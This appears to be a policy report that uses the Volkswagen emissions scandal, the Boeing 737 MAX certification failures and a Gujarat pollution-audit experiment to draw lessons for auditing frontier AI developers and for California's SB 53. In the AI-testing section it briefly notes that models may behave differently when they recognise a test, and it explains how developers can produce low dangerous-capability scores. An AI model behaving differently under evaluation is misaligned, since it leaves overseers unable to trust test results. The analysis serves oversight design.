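### What Volkswagen paid, and who took the blame

On 10 March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and importing the cars using false statements. The obstruction charge covered documents that employees destroyed as the company prepared to confess. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* reports that the court accepted a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

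The plea agreement shows how prosecutors reached that figure. They estimated the loss Volkswagen had caused and halved it to $8.5 billion because both sides risked losing at trial. Federal sentencing guidelines set the minimum fine at twice that amount, or $17.1 billion. Prosecutors took off about 20% for cooperation, then subtracted the roughly $11 billion Volkswagen had agreed to pay to customers and into a fund to offset the pollution.

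Civil penalties added $1.5 billion, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists two earlier settlements, of $14.7 billion for the 2-liter cars and $1 billion for the 3-liter ones. The total is $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car, although much of it compensated owners or paid for environmental projects. These sums suggest that American law already had adequate penalties. Volkswagen probably kept cheating because it expected regulators to go on testing cars in the laboratory, where the software worked.

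Volkswagen accepted responsibility for its employees' actions. By the time of the plea it had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three others. A grand jury had also indicted six executives and employees, five of whom the Justice Department believed to be in Germany. The sixth, Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, pleaded guilty later in 2017 and received a seven-year prison sentence. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. The supervisors described in the statement of facts all ranked below Volkswagen's management board, and the statement does not establish what the board knew.

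In Europe, much of the official criticism fell on governments. Gieseke and Gerbrandy conclude that the European Commission and the member states had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission's own scientists had pointed to possible defeat devices, but no European authority had looked for one before September 2015. The Commission said in its defence that it had lacked clear evidence, and the committee replied that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought". By March 2017, member states had imposed no financial or legal penalties on manufacturers over the affair.

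The committee's account also comes closer than most to proving capture in Carpenter's sense. A 2007 regulation set the standard for the public interest by requiring the Commission to keep the laboratory test under review and revise it if it no longer reflected real driving. The Commission and the member states then took years to agree on an on-road test. Industry experts made up more than half of the working group that drafted it, partly because the Commission lacked expertise of its own, and they kept reopening questions that the group had settled. The account is weakest on causation, because some governments wanted to spare their carmakers extra costs after the 2008 financial crisis and might have favored delay without any lobbying.

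Parliament had a stake in who was blamed, because it and the member states had jointly passed the 2007 regulation and had decided not to wait for a more realistic test. The committee's report mentions this decision, but its findings of maladministration concern only the Commission and the member states.

### Testing on the road

The EU added an on-road test to type-approval in September 2017. It uses portable equipment of the kind the West Virginia team used, so a car can no longer pass by running its emissions controls properly only on a dynamometer. But regulators multiplied the legal maximum of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer by a "conformity factor" of 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams in the on-road test. From 2020 the factor for new types of car was to fall to 1.5, or 120 milligrams. Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, which could justify some allowance, but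 Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that the factors gave governments and carmakers more leniency than was technically justified.

An on-road test can also be predictable if its rules limit the temperatures, speeds and altitudes allowed. Many European carmakers had already exploited such limits in the laboratory. Some cars weakened their emissions controls outside a temperature range close to the one used in the test, and others did so once the engine had run for about as long as the test lasted. Neither method needed software that recognized the test. The manufacturers also had a technical defence, claiming an exemption for protecting the engine, but the committee thought this was rarely justified.

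The European Parliament's *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* called for on-road tests under a wide range of conditions. In January 2017, the Commission had advised national authorities to look for defeat devices by varying the standard test in ways that manufacturers could not predict. Experts told the inquiry that the software was too complex for inspecting it to be a realistic alternative. The committee thought that requiring carmakers to disclose their emission strategies would help, but American rules already required this and Volkswagen had not complied.

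The best evidence that unpredictable tests work comes from the 3-liter engines. Regulators had asked about these engines in March and received a false answer. Soon after Volkswagen's admission, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own testing, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported. By 2 November, American and Canadian government laboratories had used the new procedures to test cars with the 3-liter engines. According to an EPA statement reprinted by ScienceBlog, that testing led directly to a second notice of violation. Volkswagen denied the charge the same day, but less than three weeks later Audi conceded that the engines had a defeat device.

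This shows that unpredictable tests can catch a cheat, but not that the European rules reduced pollution. The inquiry reported six months before the on-road test became compulsory, so it could not measure the test's effect. It found that some manufacturers had widened the temperature range of their emissions controls after the scandal, before any rule required them to. Publicity alone may have caused that change.

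### Weak tests of AI models

Frontier developers also run many of the tests used to judge how dangerous their models are. In a typical test, the developer gives a model tasks such as breaking into a computer network or correcting a faulty laboratory procedure, and counts how often it succeeds. A high score may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. Like Volkswagen, the developer knows the test in advance and benefits from a low result.

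A developer can get a low score without cheating, however, because it decides how thoroughly to test its model. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts. If it passes a test by succeeding at least once, it will pass 5% of tests that allow one attempt, about 40% of those that allow ten, and about 92% of those that allow fifty. The developer could honestly report any of these figures, but the last is the best guide to what a patient attacker could do. The score also depends on how long the model may work and on whether anyone first retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

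Weak testing of this kind resembles the European temperature bands more than Volkswagen's software. A developer can say that more attempts would have cost too much or that the release was urgent, and this may be true. The weak testing becomes sabotage only if people at the company knew that a better test would probably give a worse result and avoided it for that reason. An investigator couldn't tell this from the score and would need internal messages or a witness.

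Unannounced outside tests would help for the same reason they helped with cars, and the European Commission plans to test models itself. But AI testers depend more on the developer. The West Virginia team could examine a Volkswagen without the company's help, and the car stayed the same from one day to the next. A developer usually runs its model on its own computers, where it can see which account is using it and can change the model overnight. Outsiders also can't buy access to a model that the developer uses only internally. A regulator would need a fixed copy of the model, or at least a reliable way to confirm that testers and customers were using the same one.

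The Volkswagen case differs from AI most in measurement. The law limits NOx in an agreed unit that anyone with the right instrument can measure, so a car that emits 20 times the limit is breaking it by any reasonable method. There is no such unit for how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If an outside laboratory reported a much higher score than the developer had, the developer could reply that the laboratory had used easier tasks or more skilled assistants, and it might be right. Real use is not a simple check either. Cars pollute on every trip, but biological attacks are so rare that an unsafe model could go years without causing one.

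Regulators could reduce these disputes by fixing the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the records developers must keep. They would still need to keep the tasks secret and change them between tests, or developers could prepare their models for the test as Volkswagen prepared its cars.

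## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it, but the manufacturer's own employees do part of this work. Boeing employees did much of it for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two years later, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved flight-control software that the FAA had not properly understood.

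The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Its Democratic staff wrote the final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

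### How Boeing's staff came to act for the FAA

Congress has let the FAA delegate certification work since 1958. For decades the agency appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who checked designs on its behalf while their employer paid them. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, a program in which the FAA authorizes a whole company to select and manage the engineers who act for the agency. At Boeing these engineers are called authorized representatives. They judge whether a system meets the FAA's requirements, and in doing so represent the agency's interests, not Boeing's.

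The FAA had too few engineers to check every part of every design, and manufacturers complained that waiting for them delayed new aircraft. Supporters of delegation expected it to free the agency's engineers for the newest and riskiest features. Congress pressed the FAA to delegate more in 2012 and again in 2018. The 2018 law, enacted on 5 October, 24 days before the first MAX crash, made full delegation to an authorized company the normal arrangement.

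The FAA also treated the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, so it mainly reviewed what had changed, which gave Boeing a reason to make changes look small.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The most important change was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Two sensors on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

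Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 on order and an option on 191 more, so the requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. That money is part of c, the cost of complying, in the deterrence inequality.

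In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing engineers repeated the finding in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

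In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, they feared that if they emphasized that MCAS was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

The original MCAS worked mainly in high-speed maneuvers and could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees at a time. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled poorly when it was close to stalling at low speed. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the committee that when he approved it he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds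 to respond.

Hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual for flight crews. FAA officials agreed, not knowing that the software had just become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In August the FAA provisionally approved computer training without a simulator, which it estimated would take about two hours.

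Boeing did not redo its analysis of MCAS failures after making the system stronger. An authorized representative had asked in 2015 whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative again raised the danger of faulty sensor data, but Boeing's test pilots discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who kept countering the system could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

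The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the stronger version, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who decided on pilot training said they had not. Boeing had not sent the agency any certification documents that described the change, and the FAA's own offices did not share what they knew with each other.

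### Two crashes in five months

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A refurbished sensor that a mechanic had fitted the day before gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault and survived because a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabilizer. Their captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

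In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, again after a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

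Lion Air had a poor safety record, and a whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of faulty repairs. Bad maintenance can explain why a sensor failed, but not why one failed sensor was enough to bring down the aircraft, or why the pilots had never heard of the software that did it.

### Concealment by Boeing

The evidence of concealment is the strongest because Boeing admitted some of it. The Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy and Agrees to Pay over $2.5 Billion* (2021) announced a charge of conspiracy to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that decides what training pilots need. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. The pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS could now operate at low speed and kept this from the group, which then left MCAS out of its final report on training.

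Federal judge Reed O'Connor later ruled that the people who died were victims of this crime. He reasoned that honest disclosure would have led to training that would have prevented the crashes, as the families' lawyer Paul Cassell explains in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

Boeing also hid a fault in a warning that should have appeared whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The fault disabled the warning on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. An authorized representative agreed to the delay. The warning was part of the certified design, so Boeing was delivering aircraft that did not match their certificate.

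Deceiving the training officials and staying silent about the alert were both sabotage. The ten-second test result is harder to classify, because Boeing had no legal duty to share it. The House committee called the omission inexcusable and argued that the law should require such disclosures.

### Pressure on the engineers who acted for the FAA

In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who were authorized to represent the FAA, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. Investigators had found employees representing Boeing's interests when they should have been representing the FAA's. In a settlement that closed 13 enforcement matters, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, and the two people at the top of its delegation program promised not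 to advocate for the company.

It is less clear that pressure affected the decisions about MCAS. The committee documented four instances on the MAX program in which authorized representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests, and accepted that not all of them broke FAA rules. The engineer who warned about faulty sensor data in 2016 was willing to disagree with his colleagues but did not take the matter outside the company. The engineer who agreed to play down MCAS in 2013 may have thought the plan was reasonable. People who work beside a design team for years can come to share its judgment without being pressured. Protection from managers would help only those engineers who see a problem and want to speak up. To catch problems that the company's engineers did not recognize, the FAA needed engineers of its own who knew enough to ask about them.

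### Deference by the FAA

The House committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists at Boeing's request, for example on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a survey of the agency's aircraft certification staff, 56% thought there was too much outside influence and that it was affecting safety. The FAA also let Boeing omit a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings from the MAX, partly because of the cost. Such a system might have made the alarms in both crashes less confusing.

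This partly meets Carpenter's definition of capture. Aviation law sets a standard for the public interest, the departures from it were repeated, and career officials attributed them to Boeing. But most of these examples have little to do with MCAS. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Officials can't defer to a company about a danger they don't know exists, so ignorance probably explains more of the original certification than deference does.

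The FAA's deference to Boeing better explains what happened between the two crashes. By December 2018 the FAA had itself forecast 15 more accidents, and Boeing had told it that nobody had tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with the combination of failures that could set off MCAS. FAA officials had also deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft of the emergency directive they issued after the Lion Air crash. The agency said in its defence that it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

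### Who paid, and who answered for it

Prosecutors agreed in 2021 to suspend the charge against Boeing, and to drop it after three years if the company kept its promises. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, with $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal fine was only $243.6 million, within the range of what Boeing might have owed Southwest alone if the FAA had required simulator training. The 20-month grounding hurt the company much more than the fine did. According to PubKGroup, prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they attributed the concealment to specific individuals and did not think it was pervasive.

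Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged. His messages show that he fought hard against simulator training. "Boeing will not allow that to happen," he wrote in March 2017, and that December he boasted of the money he was saving the company. But the messages do not show that he knew how dangerous MCAS was. His lawyers argued that engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud. The acquittal does not contradict Boeing's admission, since the jury had to be sure of Forkner's own intent, but it means that no employee has been convicted of the crime Boeing admitted committing through its employees.

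The case against Boeing reopened because a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire. The Justice Department decided that May that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor, as JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024) reported. O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

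After Trump took office, the department stopped asking for a guilty plea. A new agreement in 2025 kept Boeing's fine and safety spending the same and added $444.5 million for the families, about $1.28 million for each person killed. Prosecutors said a trial might end in acquittal. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

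Dozens of families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 other families supported the deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash victims*, 2026). The appeals court rejected the appeal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). That ended the prosecution, but civil claims have continued. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

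Congress escaped most of the blame, as the European Parliament did over diesel cars. The House committee sorted its findings into six groups, all about Boeing or the FAA. None concerned the laws Congress had used to press the agency to delegate.

### The 2020 reform and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical feature. Managers may not interfere with the delegated staff, who can consult FAA advisers. These provisions respond closely to what happened with MCAS, and the plan of June 2013 would be much riskier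 for Boeing today.

The accident of January 2024 had a different cause. A door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. It also criticized the FAA's surveillance of the factory. The reform dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, so it could hardly have prevented an assembly mistake. Taking work back from Boeing's staff would not have been enough either, because the FAA had been issuing the final certificate for each new MAX itself since late 2019, and its inspectors did not notice the missing bolts.

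More direct evidence about delegation comes from a $3.1 million fine that the FAA proposed in September 2025, partly for interference with the independence of safety officials. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to approve a MAX that the colleague had judged not to comply, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. So the pressure continued after Congress had banned it, although this time the FAA found out. The proposed fine was small for Boeing, equal to about an hour and a half of gross profit at its 2018 rate.

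### The case for delegation, and what carries over to AI

Even after the crashes, few people proposed that the FAA do all certification work itself. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources. More staff would not remove its dependence on manufacturers, because the people who design a plane know it best. Flying also became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work, which at least shows that delegation is compatible with a good safety record. The inspector general made 14 recommendations for improving certification and the oversight of Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all.

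An AI regulator would have stronger reasons to delegate and be less able to notice when delegation was failing. The FAA had detailed design standards, its own engineers and test pilots, and decades of accident investigations, and it still misunderstood a piece of the 737 MAX's software. Governments have nothing comparable for frontier models. If employees of OpenAI or Google certified models for the government, they would face the same conflict of interest as Boeing's representatives. They would at least need to be able to report to the regulator without going through their managers, and the regulator would need staff who could understand the reports.

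Officials approved the pilot training based on a description of MCAS that was out of date because the system had since been expanded. AI developers often change a model after testing it, by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and a safety assessment can become obsolete in the same way. A regulator would need to know about such changes and be able to order new tests.

Prosecutors could charge Boeing with fraud because its employees misled FAA officials who were deciding what training pilots would need. If no agency has to approve an AI model before release, its developer can still break the law by lying to officials, but it may never have to tell them anything specific enough to be a lie.

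Aviation regulators usually delegate routine checks to the manufacturer and keep the novel ones for themselves. That division is hard to apply to frontier AI because nearly all the most important judgments, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, are novel, and they are the ones the government is least equipped to make. A legislature could assign these judgments to private auditors instead of the developer's employees, but auditors paid by the developer would also have a reason to please it.

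## The Gujarat audit experiment: what changes when the audited firm no longer pays its auditor

To find out how often auditors favor the firms that pay them, someone has to repeat their audits. Economists did this in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports their two-year experiment, which changed how pollution auditors were hired and paid.

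### Auditors that plants chose and paid

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Many of these plants had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year, for about a day each time, and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. They then sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

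The rules included safeguards against auditors who favored their clients. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

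The safeguards achieved little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants that disclosed a payment reported paying about $480 on average. Properly auditing a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors probably reported pollution levels they had never measured. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the board ignored the reports, but they lost.

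### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to hire a private audit firm in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was about $900, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

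The fourth change, made in the second year, tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The score averaged the differences across nine pollution measures, so an auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could still score well. This made the score better at detecting bias than carelessness.

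Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

### How much auditors had been hiding

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that only 41% of plants met the limit and that 19% were in that range.

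Clustering just below a limit does not prove fraud, because plants might clean up exactly as much as the law demands, or industry might have captured the regulator and obtained a limit that most plants could just meet. But the colleges did not find the same cluster, as they would have in either case.

Across all pollutants, the regression estimates imply the following figures:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
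|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 81% and auditors' understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed system still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for particulates, while the colleges found 14% there.

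The same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed, which counts against the explanation that more honest auditors joined the reformed system. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the reformed one.

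### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audit visits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. However, the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the plants had records of violations.

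The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Plants could cut pollution substantially and still break the law because many had been so far over the limit. For example, one measure of water pollution is how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays. Plants whose wastewater received no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per liter on this measure, against a limit of 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams, would leave that average at almost five times the limit.

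The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because of how the board penalized violations. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 50% over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest audits made every violator more likely to be caught, but only the worst were likely to face a severe penalty.

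Even an honest auditor can't inform the state about a plant that avoids the audit, and better audits did not lead more plants to file reports. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants failed to submit one in a given year. Some had closed or claimed that the rule did not apply to them, but there are signs that especially dirty plants under the old system tended not to file.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions and that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

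### Why no single change gets the credit

The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements separately, so they introduced all three together. The experiment therefore does not show that having someone other than the plant pay the auditor would work by itself.

They also expected the changes to depend on one another. If auditors received a higher fee but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If colleges checked the readings but plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. And if officials assigned auditors at random but left the price at its old level, auditors would still lose money on honest audits. Even the new fee was only about $420 above the old average price, while taking the measurements properly added about $520 to an auditor's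 costs.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other reforms, so its effect can be examined separately. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. Reports in the other group showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomize it, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed.

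The bonus resembles the vigilant incentive in Bova and colleagues' model, with the engineering colleges there to discover what the auditors missed.

### More inspections, hardly any more compliance

A government could also send its own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment by the same economists, which ran alongside the first. They worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to go, and compliance rose only slightly.

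The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose where to go, they concentrated on plants they suspected. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that looked dirtiest might receive ten. Inspectors found more extreme violators this way than through random visits, which were more likely to find moderate violations that the board seldom punished severely.

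Duflo and colleagues used a model to estimate the effects of inspections under different rules. In their simulations, visits that the regulator targets reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The model assumes that the regulator chooses targets to reduce pollution as much as possible, whereas a captured regulator might use that discretion to avoid inspecting firms it favors. The inspection data are somewhat reassuring, since the board did use its discretion to inspect extreme violators. But it knew little about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

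The two experiments' findings about randomness are consistent, because random assignment prevented plants from choosing a lenient auditor, while random inspections prevented the regulator from using what it knew to decide which plants to inspect.

### What Gujarat kept

The board has expanded the reforms across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which all four economists belong. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a particular plant. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed cost. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of these audits. It puts the original fall in emissions at 28% for air and water together, although the 2013 paper found no clear effect on air pollution.

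India has since adopted national rules on environmental audits, which took effect on 29 August 2025 (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). The rules allow auditors to be assigned at random and are meant to supplement government monitoring (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*). The Law and Other Things article *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

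### Auditing a handful of AI developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, but they believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth wherever the audited firm hires and pays them. An AI developer that hires its own auditor can shop for a lenient one, just as a textile factory could. Gujarat's experience also suggests that qualifications, term limits and the threat of decertification are weak protection if nobody checks the auditors' work, and a law on AI audits could easily include all three without requiring such checks.

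Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organizations can competently assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in the experiment. If there were three auditors and five developers, each auditor would expect to be assigned to every developer before long, and might hope to sell it consulting work in the meantime. California's proposal that officials assign auditors would stop a developer from picking its favorite, but auditors would still have a reason to be lenient unless the law also restricted their other business with developers. An auditor would also need time to learn how a company trains and tests its models. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

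The researchers note that in the United States even very concentrated audit markets have not kept reports reliable without regulatory oversight, although a small market might help because an auditor with few competitors has more reputation to lose.

Having few audits also weakens the checks on auditors. Repeating 20% of the work gave a useful accuracy score in Gujarat because each auditor took many readings at several plants. With five developers and one audit each per year, checking 20% of the audits would mean repeating one. A regulator with only a handful of scores also couldn't look for suspicious clusters just below a limit, as the researchers did. It would have to repeat some of the work in every audit, which may be affordable when there are so few.

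Pay for accuracy is the hardest change to transfer to AI audits, because it requires a correct answer to check the audit against. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures to measure the same pollutants at the same outlet. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of danger, so two competent ones can disagree in good faith. If the fee depended on matching a second evaluator, auditors would have a reason to predict that evaluator's opinion, and one who found a danger by a new method might lose money. A bonus would make more sense for the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the developer ran the tests it claims, whether its records include every incident, and whether a fixed test on a fixed copy of the model gives the reported score.

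An honest audit must also have consequences, as it did for Gujarat's dirtiest plants. The White House Accord sets no penalty for a bad result. Assigning its auditors at random and paying them well might make their reports more truthful, but it would give developers little more reason to act on them.

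## California's SB 53: firms write the safety rules they must follow

California's SB 53 requires the companies it regulates to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. That gives them more control than Gujarat's factories had, which could influence who measured their pollution but not the limits set by the state. SB 53 is the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and a watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking it.

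### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Written by state senator Scott Wiener, it would have made developers test some models for safety before release and hire outside auditors. OpenAI and other large technology companies fought it, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

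In June 2025, experts advising the governor published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which emphasized transparency and reporting. A month later, Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The July version still required independent audits, but only from 2030, because a California Assembly committee wanted to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

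Late amendments removed the audits. They also raised the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The attorney general lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, and the state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature. One definition became stricter, since the July bill covered risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people and the final law covers risks to more than 50. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

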